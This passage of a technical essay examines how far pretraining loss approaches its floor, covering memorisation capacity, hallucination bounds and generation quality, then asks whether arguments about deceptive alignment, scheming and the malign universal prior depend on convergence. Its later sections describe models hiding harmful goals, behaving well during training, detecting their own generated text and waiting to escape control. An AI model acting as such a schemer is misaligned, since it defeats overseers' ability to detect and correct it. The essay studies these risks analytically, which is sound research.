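*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity with random strings instead. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Models with up to 20 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the experiment, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 in a test with random labels.

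Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can't memorise a typical pretraining corpus. To reproduce the text exactly, a perfect predictor would still need extra information about every choice it could not predict. Using the corrected Chinchilla loss floor of 1.82 nats per token, that extra information is about 2.6 bits per token.

| | 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Chinchilla: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion |
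|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 29 billion bits | 252 billion bits |
| Unpredictable content of the corpus | 39 trillion bits | 3.7 trillion bits |
| Share that would fit | 0.07% | 7% |

Duplicate documents would reduce the amount to memorise, and the floor is uncertain, but neither is likely to close a gap of more than a thousandfold. If the small model's parameters stored only quotations, they would also have no room for general patterns.

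Morris and colleagues found that models trained on small sets of real text memorised individual passages. Once the text exceeded the models' capacity, they memorised less of each passage, and their loss on new text fell rapidly. With enough text and no duplicates, they completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen.

### Competition for space

A model with limited capacity does best on average by storing whatever lowers the loss most per bit. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) compare this to packing a knapsack in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on a mixture of web text and biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise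 quickly once the share of biographies exceeded about 30%.

A thousand exposures are therefore not always enough. If learning general web text reduces loss more for the same capacity, a small model may never learn the facts, however long it trains. Larger models learned the biographies even when they made up a smaller share of the training data. Gu and colleagues found the same sudden change when they replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line, so the competition for capacity affects some reasoning skills as well as facts.

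One remedy was to remove some of the biographies at random and show the remaining ones more often. The models then learned more facts in total, because each remaining fact contributed more to the loss.

Other experiments also suggest that reliable recall takes hundreds of exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models with 360 million parameters on ordinary text with invented facts added. Their accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 recalled the details of computer-science papers almost word for word once the papers had more than about 1,000 citations, though citations are only a rough proxy for exposures.

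However, frequency only partly determines which facts a model knows. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with 1 billion parameters through pretraining and found that it learned some facts mentioned no more than ten times and forgot some mentioned more than 1,000 times. Because models forget, the timing of mentions also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites experiments in which each mention of a fact made a small change to the model that faded unless the fact came up again. The stopping point can therefore determine whether a model still knows a moderately rare fact.

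### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern can predict. The limit depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

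where m is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If 20% of a billion birthday examples appear only once, m is 364 and the bound is about 19%, minus δ.

The errors in this proof come from facts the model has never seen. If many people appear only once in a sample, the sample must have missed many more, and the singleton rate estimates how often the next question will be about one of the people it missed. A calibrated model that answers such a question has to spread its probability over the possible dates, so it will nearly always be wrong.

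The argument applies even to a model that hasn't converged. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss would change if you scaled the model's higher probabilities up or down together. If δ were large, this simple change would lower the loss, and training would soon make it. A model can therefore be well calibrated long before it has learned most facts. A perfect predictor would avoid these errors if the training distribution contained no false statements, but Kalai and colleagues note that training one would take a prohibitive amount of data.

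Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic. This result describes what the best possible learning method could do. The experiments on exposures show that neural networks trained by gradient descent need far more than two examples of a fact to learn it, so real error rates can be well above the theorem's lower bound.

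The theorem also applies only to calibrated models that answer. Post-training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure, which avoids a false statement but leaves the model without the missing fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the ability to decline as the reason that hallucinations are not inevitable.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never learned from facts it saw but stored too coarsely. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so a model with fewer than 8.5 bits available per birthday must get some wrong, even if it has seen them all. More text can supply the facts the model never learned, but storing facts more precisely requires a larger model or fewer facts sharing its capacity.

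### Why equal losses can hide different gaps

For example, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives the same loss, 2.022 nats, for two models from the earlier comparison of model sizes: an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens and a 33.8-billion-parameter model trained on 0.64 trillion. Suppose a fact appears once in every 10 billion tokens of the training text.

| | 8 billion parameters | 33.8 billion parameters |
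|---|---|---|
| Exposures to the fact | 1,500 | 64 |
| Capacity for facts at 2 bits per parameter | 16 billion bits | 68 billion bits |
| Likely reason for missing the fact | too little space | too few exposures |

The larger model would use only part of its capacity, because 64 exposures are too few to reach 2 bits per parameter. It might lack many moderately rare facts that the smaller model knows, but make up for this by predicting other things better. Further training would mainly help the larger model, since 84% of the smaller one's excess loss comes from its size.

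Architecture can produce similar differences. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2-type models stored 1.3 times as much knowledge as models built like LLaMA and Mistral after 100 exposures to each fact, but about the same amount after 1,000. They point out that a model can reach a lower loss by improving on simple text while getting slightly worse on harder text, or by reasoning better without knowing more.

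Rare facts have so little effect on the average loss that a tiny improvement on common words can make up for not learning them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that even two models with the same loss on every kind of training text could compute their predictions differently, and then behave differently on text unlike their training data.

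## Do claims about a perfect predictor hold for an imperfect one?

AI alignment researchers often reason about a perfect predictor, a model whose loss can't fall any further. The training objective determines how such a model behaves, so they can leave out architecture and data. Real models finish training with some excess loss, about 0.157 nats per token in the corrected estimate for Chinchilla. Whether a conclusion about the perfect predictor also holds for them depends on why the argument assumed the loss was at its minimum.

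### Outer alignment at the optimum

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines a training objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", pursues ends that people would not judge harmful. A footnote explains the limit as optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters, in use as well as in training. Making as many paperclips as possible is not an outer aligned objective, because perfect training would only make the model better at maximising paperclips.

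The definition doesn't claim that any model reaches the optimum. It separates faults in the objective from faults in the training.

Lukas Finnveden argued in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that a model with optimal predictions has no "wiggle room". If it answers every science question correctly, it can't alter an answer to gain influence, because that would make the answer wrong. He also pointed out that training a model to imitate a person is the same as training it to predict what the person would do, so imitation can't be safer than prediction at the optimum.

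Finnveden made an exception for predictions that change what they predict. If people act on a forecast, several different forecasts might each come true once published, and the optimum then leaves the model a choice. (This doesn't arise in pretraining on a fixed corpus.)

He also found it surprisingly hard to define optimal prediction for text that nobody has written, which includes most possible prompts. His preferred definition starts with all the ways history could have gone since some past date because of quantum chance, and keeps only the histories in which researchers trained the same model on the same data. The held-out text in those histories then determines the optimal prediction. He admits that this is contrived. But without some definition of this kind, there is no fact about what a perfect predictor would do with an unusual prompt.

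A model whose loss is still above the minimum can make large errors on some tokens. With an average excess loss of 0.15 nats, it could give the correct token a probability about 150 (e⁵) times too low on 3% of tokens, if it were perfect on the rest. With 0.01 nats, it could do so on 0.2% of tokens.

In a comment under the post, Finnveden wrote that training only needs to produce a model that does well enough to be aligned, which may be short of optimal. That seems right, but a developer can't tell from the loss when a model has reached that point, because the loss averages over situations that differ greatly in importance.

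The definition is more useful for finding faults in an objective than for showing that a model trained on it will behave well. If people on the web usually get a certain medical question wrong, a perfect predictor of web text would get it wrong just as often. More pretraining on the same text therefore won't fix the error, and the developer has to change the data, the prompt or the objective. Even when an objective meets the definition, a model trained on it may still behave badly where its predictions are inaccurate.

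### Must a model learn every pattern in text?

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay that Greenblatt (2023) criticises in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, uses the limit more boldly. It compares a language model to the laws of physics in a simulated world. In this comparison, the characters in the text are simulated, and they can have goals that the model doesn't share. The essay argues that if the loss keeps falling, the model must eventually learn to predict every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning, planning and the use of all recorded knowledge.

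The author left open whether existing methods could produce a perfect predictor, but noted that they might not, because some predictions might be too hard to learn or the text might not contain enough information to improve them.

If the excess loss reaches zero, every next-token probability is the true one, and multiplying a document's next-token probabilities gives the true probability of that document. Text sampled from the model then has exactly the same distribution as real text, so no test could distinguish the two.

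The claim that a perfect predictor must have learned every pattern in its data doesn't hold for an imperfect one, which can lack any pattern that is rare enough. Scaling laws suggest that learning the last patterns would take enormous amounts of compute. Models with lower losses still tend to have learned more patterns. The distinction between a model and its characters doesn't depend on the loss, since even a crude model can continue both sides of an argument.

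One of Greenblatt's objections applies to perfect predictors too. He prompted an OpenAI model with the start of a news story about John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few samples, he estimated that the model assigned about 90% probability to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The prompt doesn't settle which of the newspaper's writers wrote the story, or when, so the right prediction is an average over many possible authors rather than a simulation of one.

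His other objection is that a model can be very good at predicting text and very bad at writing it.

### How a good predictor can write badly

During training, a model predicts the next token of existing text. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, and once those contain a mistake, the text may be unlike anything in the corpus.

Greenblatt imagines adding a token to a model's vocabulary that never occurs in real text. The model gives it a probability of 1% at every step and scales down its other predictions to match. This raises the loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But the model has a 99.996% chance of producing the added token at least once in 1,000 tokens. It could write anything after that, because the loss doesn't depend on predictions that follow a token absent from the training text.

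In another of his examples, the first 30 tokens of every document are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse, so a model can't work out the second 30 tokens from the first. Once it has seen all 60, though, it can check whether they match. They always match in real documents and almost never in documents the model writes. The model could therefore detect when it is generating text, and behave in any way from then on without affecting its training loss.

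The hash example also shows that a model may be unable to reach the entropy floor for reasons unrelated to stopping early. In principle the hash almost determines the random text, so that text adds very little to the floor. A model that can't reverse the hash has a large excess loss on that text, however long it trains.

#### An excess of 0.15 nats over 500 tokens

Small errors add up over a passage. Let p(x) be the true probability of a 500-token passage x, and q(x) the probability under a model. Each is a product of 500 next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of 500 terms. On real text, each term averages to the model's excess loss. For an excess of 0.15 nats, close to the estimate for Chinchilla,

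average of ln( p(x) / q(x) ) = 500 × 0.15 = 75

Real passages are therefore e⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10³², times likelier on average under the true distribution than under the model. (This is a geometric average, because the calculation averages logarithms.)

If the model's errors are small and evenly spread, the sum varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of about √(2 × 75), or 12. Nearly every real passage would then be many orders of magnitude more probable under the true distribution than under the model. The average alone doesn't guarantee this, because the same 75 nats could come from very large errors on one passage in a hundred and perfect predictions on the other 99.

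The calculation refutes the idea that a model with an excess of 0.15 nats is practically the same as the true distribution. But it averages over passages that people wrote, so it doesn't measure the quality of what the model writes. Two imaginary models, both with an excess of 0.15 nats, show how far apart the quality can be:

- One has a 14% chance at every step of producing a junk token that real text never contains, and otherwise uses the true probabilities. A 500-token sample from it contains about 70 pieces of junk.
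- The other almost always writes about beekeeping, exactly as real authors do, and makes every passage on any other subject e⁷⁵ times too unlikely. Each sample is flawless, and only the lack of variety gives the model away.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) also shows that an image model can have a low loss and still produce mostly bad samples. It mixes an excellent model with one that produces white noise, and draws from the noise 99% of the time. The mixture gives every image at least 1% of the probability it has under the excellent model, so the loss for a whole image rises by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. The same increase spread over a 500-token passage would be about 0.009 nats per token. Conversely, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing samples but has a very high loss on new images.

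Theis and colleagues add that the noisy mixture could still work well in practice. Given part of a real image, it would put almost all its weight on the excellent model and so fill in the rest well. A low loss is therefore better evidence about how a model continues real text than about what it writes without a prompt.

Greenblatt thought the models of early 2023 showed signs of the problem because they often fell into repetitive loops when sampled at their own probabilities, but he wasn't confident in this interpretation. Post-training changes what a model writes, so a chatbot's fluency is only indirect evidence about its base model.

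### Guarantees that allow some excess loss

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, ask when generated text could pass for real text under a limited inspection. Their tests look at a prompt and the next k tokens, then output yes or no. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for generated text and for real text. For any test at all,

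advantage ≤ √( k × excess loss / 2 )

An advantage can't exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on it once k is greater than 2 divided by the excess loss. The table gives that length for several values of the excess loss, along with the other measures above.

| Excess loss per token | How much likelier real 500-token passages are under the true distribution | Junk tokens per 500, if junk caused all the excess | Longest window with any guarantee |
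|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 × 10³² times | 70 | 13 tokens |
| 0.05 | 7 × 10¹⁰ times | 24 | 40 tokens |
| 0.01 | 148 times | 5 | 200 tokens |
| 0.001 | 1.6 times | 0.5 | 2,000 tokens |

The excess loss would have to be below 0.00004 nats per token to guarantee that no test has an advantage above 0.1 over 500 tokens. Reaching that would take roughly 10²⁰ times Chinchilla's compute, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula.

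The main theorem of Cao and Vempala avoids this requirement. Suppose a test can tell a model's text from real text with some advantage. Making the continuations it flags less likely would lower the model's loss by at least the square of that advantage, divided by 4k. A slightly larger model could contain the test and make this correction, so developers don't need to know the test. If they find the best model of one size, and the best model of the next size up improves the loss by less than this amount, then with high probability no test of limited size can tell the first model's text from real text with that advantage.

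A model can therefore pass every limited test while its excess loss is still above zero. It needs to converge only in the weaker sense of reaching the lowest loss its size allows, and making it slightly larger must barely reduce that loss. For an advantage of 0.1 over 500 tokens, the reduction must be less than 0.000005 nats. Actual pretraining is nowhere near that, since stopping early alone left Chinchilla's loss about 0.075 nats higher. The proof is also for recurrent networks, an older type than the transformer, and the time needed to run the model it guarantees can grow exponentially with the length of the window.

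The source of the excess loss also matters. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how errors build up as a model generates longer sequences. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the true distribution, enough training data makes whole sequences accurate, and the amount needed doesn't grow with their length. If no setting does, the errors can grow in proportion to the length, even when a different setting from the one training finds would generate good sequences. In the worst case, any training method that adds up losses token by token has this problem. Other methods avoid it in theory but take impractical amounts of computation.

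Rohatgi and colleagues' results suggest that the size term in the Chinchilla formula is a bigger problem for long documents than the data term, but their worst cases are mathematical constructions, not measurements of real language models.

### Asking a predictor about the world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to get useful research from a very good predictor. It compares the process that collects and filters training text to a set of cameras pointed at the world. A language model predicts what the cameras will show, and the prompt gives what they have shown so far. A developer would describe a situation in which capable people had done the research, and the model would predict what they wrote.

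An ideal model would take any observation as a prompt, infer which states of the world could have produced it, and predict accurately from there. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that real models fall short of this, but regard the gap as a question of accuracy. They expect a model to represent the surroundings of a text's author in more detail than the rest of the world, because modeling distant events improves its prediction of the text very little.

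The loss gives little assurance about this use, because the most valuable prompts describe unusual situations. If one document in a million begins like the prompt, an average excess loss of 0.001 nats still allows an excess of up to 1,000 nats per token after such openings, which is effectively no limit. If the training distribution could never produce the prompt, even zero excess loss doesn't constrain the answer. The proposal therefore depends on how the model generalises. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that if all we know about a model is that it was trained on prediction, we can't safely do anything with it.

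Researchers tested how an imperfect predictor handles unusual prompts by giving an OpenAI model newspaper articles with altered dates and asking whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, but it might reject the same article dated 2050 and accept it dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years that had none, and a report on snow in New York dated to July.

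The main warning in *Conditioning Predictive Models* still applies to an imperfect predictor, because it concerns which author the model is predicting. If a prompt makes a hostile AI the most likely author of the next text, the model's best guess is what a hostile AI would write. By analogy, Hubinger and colleagues argue that you shouldn't trust a person who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, even though that person isn't superintelligent. Lower accuracy makes the imitation less capable, but it doesn't make the text safe to act on.

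### What the data leave undetermined

A perfect predictor would also be only as useful as the text it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution exists. A perfect predictor would probably have written something similar. Documents with such headings rarely contain a solution, so a model that could write one would predict less accurately if it did. When the researchers changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the output at least looked like an attempt at a solution.

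Clever prompting helps only up to a point. A page on today's web that claims to be a textbook from 2050 is most likely fiction, or an example in a discussion of prompting. A prompt that makes a real solution the most likely continuation might need to contain so much information that whoever wrote it had nearly worked out the answer.

Different causes can also produce the same text. For instance, many theories of human psychology might fit everything people have written. A perfect predictor would weigh those theories correctly, but it might still not know which was true. People settle such questions with experiments that change one thing and hold the others fixed, but a model in pretraining can't choose what it observes.

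A predictor isn't limited to what the people who wrote its training text knew. A corpus contains measurements, logs and research findings that no single person has read together, and better prediction may require conclusions that nobody has drawn from them. The predictor is limited by what the data imply, which varies between datasets. Perfect prediction of random digits, for example, would involve no knowledge at all. Reinforcement learning can go beyond the original text because the model's own attempts become new data, but only where someone or something can judge which attempts succeeded.

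### Does prediction demand more than human ability?

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He imagines a list on the web in which each line gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. The list's author could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is much harder.

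Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Writers can spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict as it goes, and scientists can copy down results that the model has to predict without seeing the experiment. Yudkowsky also distinguishes making errors from predicting them. An actress who knows a man well enough to foresee his mistakes can play him convincingly without being as error-prone as he is.

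This also resolves an apparent conflict with the argument about what the data determine. Predicting a text can take far more ability than the text shows, so predicting people's text perfectly could take abilities that no person has, even though the predictor's samples would still read like people's writing.

Yudkowsky called it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that this compares a perfect score on one task with an ordinary performance on another. A commenter defended a more modest reading, that practically every task, including chess, calculating digits of pi and predicting text, leaves room for improvement above human level. Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. Another commenter made the point in terms of the gradient, saying that for a model with roughly human abilities, some changes that lower the loss still lead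 towards greater ability.

On that reading, the argument doesn't need a perfect predictor. It claims only that training pushes a model toward any skill that would lower its loss. But it doesn't show how strong the push is. If a line with two 20-digit primes turned up once in a billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the loss by about 42 nats on each such line, or 0.00000004 nats per token on average. Doubling the training text of Qwen3-8B would lower its loss by over 100,000 times as much, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. A model could train for a very long time before factoring was worth learning, and gradient descent might never find a way to do it.

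Models had passed people at next-token prediction well before 2023. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in web text. The participants were right 29% of the time on average, and GPT-3 56%. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference, as seven people who each made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

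First-guess accuracy doesn't measure loss, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but they can judge how much more likely one token is than another. Fifty-four people took part, and those who finished a full set of questions gave 1,640 such judgments. From these the researchers estimated a human loss, which was higher than the loss of the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often badly calibrated. Unfamiliar tokens may also have made the task harder for people, since the gap between people and models in first-guess accuracy narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

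The losses of later models kept falling, so the training objective kept rewarding improvement past the human level. But predicting text better than people do guarantees little about a model's other abilities. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 even though they predicted text less well. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, many of which depend on facts that no single person remembers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at prediction and still plan poorly.

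## Do arguments about deceptive or malign models depend on convergence?

Models with equal losses can behave differently outside their training data. Arguments about deception are therefore about which of many well-scoring models a training run would produce, and whether that model might be behaving well only to serve some other goal. Several of these arguments assume that training has run to its limit, so early stopping weakens them. Early stopping also weakens the case for thinking that training would have removed a harmful goal.

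### Deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, introduced the idea in its modern form and called it deceptive alignment. A network might learn to pursue an objective different from the one it was trained on. If it also understood that training alters models that score badly, it could protect its objective by behaving well until it could act freely. To do this, the network must have an objective that extends beyond the current training step, know about the training process, and expect the threat of modification to end.

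In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argued that training would produce such models by default. He assumed "the limit of adversarial training", in which developers keep adding situations that expose a model's mistakes until it can only do well by fully understanding what they want. In one of his examples, an agent trained to collect a gold coin in a video game learned to go right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen. Moving the coin around corrects that mistake.

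At this limit, three kinds of model behave perfectly in training. One has the developers' goal built in, another aims to find out what the developers want and do it, and a deceptive one has an unrelated goal and behaves well for strategic reasons. Because all three score the same, which one training produces depends on how gradient descent reaches a solution. Hubinger considered two ways this could happen.

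If training is highly path-dependent, similar runs can end in very different models, and the order of learning matters. A model starts with rough proxies, such as going right. Gradient descent improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together, so the model probably learns how training works before its proxies are perfect. At that point, it knows things about what the developers want that its proxies don't reflect. Hubinger argued that the easiest way to make the model use this knowledge is to turn a proxy into a long-term goal. A model that wants coins in the distant future has a reason to use everything it knows to please its developers now. Making the model care directly about what the developers want would take a long series of small corrections.

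This account doesn't require the loss to converge, because each change only has to improve the score faster than the alternatives do. But there must be enough room left to improve the score. If training stops while a rough proxy for the intended goal still scores nearly perfectly, there is little pressure to replace it with either deception or a better goal. The likely result is a model with a slightly wrong goal and no strategy for hiding it, which ordinary tests have a better chance of catching.

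If training has low path dependence, every run ends at essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a small network trained on arithmetic makes no progress for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. As evidence against it, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

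The low-path-dependence argument relies on convergence much more. Even if all runs would converge to the same model, a run stopped early may not produce a model with the same properties. For instance, stopping a grokking run before the network switches from memorizing to generalizing leaves it without the general algorithm.

Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that pretraining alone would not produce deception, because predicting text is a simple objective that a model might learn directly. He worried more about later training on complex goals such as human approval. He argued that more training would not help once a model is deceptive, because every long-term goal then leads to the same good behaviour and therefore the same score.

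### Counting the possible goals

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the same possibility "scheming" and defines it as performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. It puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, aware of its situation and trained with standard methods. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* gives a much lower figure and lists four properties a model would need before it could become deceptively aligned, including goal-directed behaviour.

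Carlsmith's main reason for concern is a counting argument. If performing well in training is a good way to gain power, almost any long-term goal would motivate a model to perform well, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. In a strict version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible models are schemers than not. Carlsmith relies on a weaker, "hazy" version, in which the possibility deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer.

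Hubinger's argument at the limit covers models with perfect scores, but Carlsmith's requires only high scores, so it can apply to a run that stops early. Accepting lower scores lets in schemers whose plotting reduces their reward somewhat, but it also lets in harmless models with bad habits or slightly wrong goals, and nobody knows which group grows more.

#### Small costs and slack

A related argument is that training favours simple models, and that schemers can have very simple goals because almost any goal will do. But a schemer also has to work out that it should behave well, and watch for a chance to stop. Carlsmith compared the two effects with a rough calculation. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input and uses ten of them to decide to behave well, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. A simpler goal might save a millionth of its parameters, or 0.0001%.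 On these numbers the extra computation outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but Carlsmith noted that other factors could easily outweigh both, including "how early you stop training".

We can use the corrected Chinchilla formula to estimate the effect of losing some of a network's computation, if we assume this does as much harm as losing the same share of its parameters. For a model of Chinchilla's size, losing 0.1% would raise the training loss by about 0.00003 nats, and losing 0.0001% would raise it by about 0.00000003. Chinchilla's training stopped with the loss about 0.075 nats above its converged value, more than 2,500 times the larger of these effects. The comparison is loose, because Carlsmith was concerned with reward across all of training, not only predicting text. A small but steady pressure can also add up over many steps, though it has less time to do so in a shorter run.

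Carlsmith, in the section *On "slack" in training*, used "slack" to mean how much room training leaves for models that score below their potential. If there is little slack, the fact that a model would waste reward is a good reason not to expect training to produce it, but if there is a lot, such models remain possible, whether or not they are schemers.

Carlsmith suggested that longer training on more data might reduce slack. He tentatively favoured less slack, because developers could then be more confident about what kind of model they would get. He thought relying on slack for safety was wishful, since a model that departs from a flawed training goal won't necessarily depart in a good direction.

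Some problems remain even when slack is low. If coins are the only gold objects in training, an agent that pursues anything gold scores exactly as well as one that pursues coins, however long training lasts. Telling them apart takes different data, such as a level with gold cupcakes.

#### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems with 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets nearly all the others wrong, but the trained network generalised.

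Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on their training images but no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these bad networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. Gradient descent doesn't choose at random among all functions that fit. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

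Commenters replied that the overfitting comparison should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to more parameter settings than a complicated one does, so counting settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. On this view, the counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument, and the success of deep learning doesn't refute either.

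Another commenter asked what counting adds to the argument once simplicity supplies the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but you can still be confident that the bias is near 0.6. The same commenter returned to the coin-collecting game, where placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix the agent's behaviour. Many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned the intended one, well short of any limit of adversarial training. This is good evidence against the claim that training always produces the wrong goal, but weaker evidence about scheming, because an agent that simple can't plan to deceive anyone.

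*Risks from Learned Optimization* and the work that followed also treat a model's goals as distinct things that can be counted. Belrose and Pope think a goal is usually just a convenient description of behaviour, so there may be no separate "goal slot" for training to fill. If they are right, a model whose training stops early has a set of habits, some better learned than others, and there is no definite answer to which single goal it ended up with.

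*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. That probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random. "Random" has no meaning until you specify how you choose the chord. In the discussion, the author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train models.

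A commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing. The author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The stopping point is likewise part of how training selects a model, so a count of fully trained models omits something that affects the probabilities.

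### The malign universal prior

A separate argument concerns an ideal predictor that treats every possible computer program as a possible explanation for its data. Each program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), and these starting weights form the universal prior. Programs lose weight when they predict badly.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior might be malign, and Mark Xu restated the case in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). A short program can describe a simple universe, and intelligent beings might evolve inside it. They could realise that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions, and arrange for part of their universe to match such a predictor's data. Their forecasts would be accurate until they wanted to influence a particular one. If their program is shorter than a program that describes the data's real source, it could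 carry more weight in the prior.

The argument assumes unlimited computation, but not a loss at the entropy floor. If some program of length ℓ gives the true probabilities, the ideal predictor's expected excess loss, added up over all the data it will ever see, is at most

ℓ · ln 2

For a program of a million bits, that comes to about 693,000 nats. Spread over 15 trillion tokens, it is less than 0.00000005 nats per token, millions of times closer to the floor than Chinchilla. Yet 20 of those nats could fall on a single decisive forecast, where the predictor would give the true outcome a probability about 500 million times too low. A tiny average excess loss therefore doesn't rule out manipulation, although a predictor with no excess loss on that forecast could not be manipulated there.

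Stopping before convergence is probably the weakest reason to doubt that this argument applies to language models. A network does too little computation per token to simulate a universe, and gradient descent doesn't compare all possible programs. Belrose and Pope point out that the ideal predictor is impossible to build and that neural networks are nothing like it. A network would make similar well-timed errors only if training produced something goal-directed inside it, and whether training does so is already the question in arguments about deceptive alignment.

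### What a loss curve can't show

An average loss can hide large errors in rare situations. An extra loss of 5 nats in one context in a million adds only 0.000005 nats per token to the average. This is too little to measure: if the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 100 million test tokens has a random error of about 0.0002 nats, which is 40 times larger. A test aimed at that context would reveal the problem immediately, but someone would have to know which context to test.

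How far training corrects such an error depends on how often the context appears in the training data. The next table uses the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 8B was trained on.

| Frequency of the context | Appearances in training | Effect of a 5-nat error on the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 15 million | 0.000005 |
| One in a billion | 15,000 | 0.000000005 |
| One in a trillion | 15 | 0.000000000005 |
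| Never | 0 | 0 |

No loss curve would show any of these errors, but the training data contains many examples that could correct the most frequent one. Models can recall most facts after about a thousand exposures, so millions of examples may well be enough, though fifteen probably aren't.

A schemer's harmful behaviour belongs in the last row. By assumption, the schemer waits for a real opportunity to escape control. Training contains no such opportunity, so even unlimited training on the same data would not directly shape what the model does when one arises. Training could remove the harmful goal only through its side effects, such as the 0.1% of computation it uses in Carlsmith's example, and a run that stops early may leave those in place.

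The same reasoning undermines some arguments for expecting schemers. The claim that gradient descent must find the deceptive solution because it scores slightly better, or is slightly simpler, also depends on training being sensitive to tiny differences. Before a model understands its situation, training can even work against a schemer's goals, because pursuing them openly lowers the model's reward.

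### When the simpler model wins

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a result from Bayesian statistics to show how a finite amount of data can favour a worse model. They compare a simple solution with a more complicated one that has a lower loss. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is roughly

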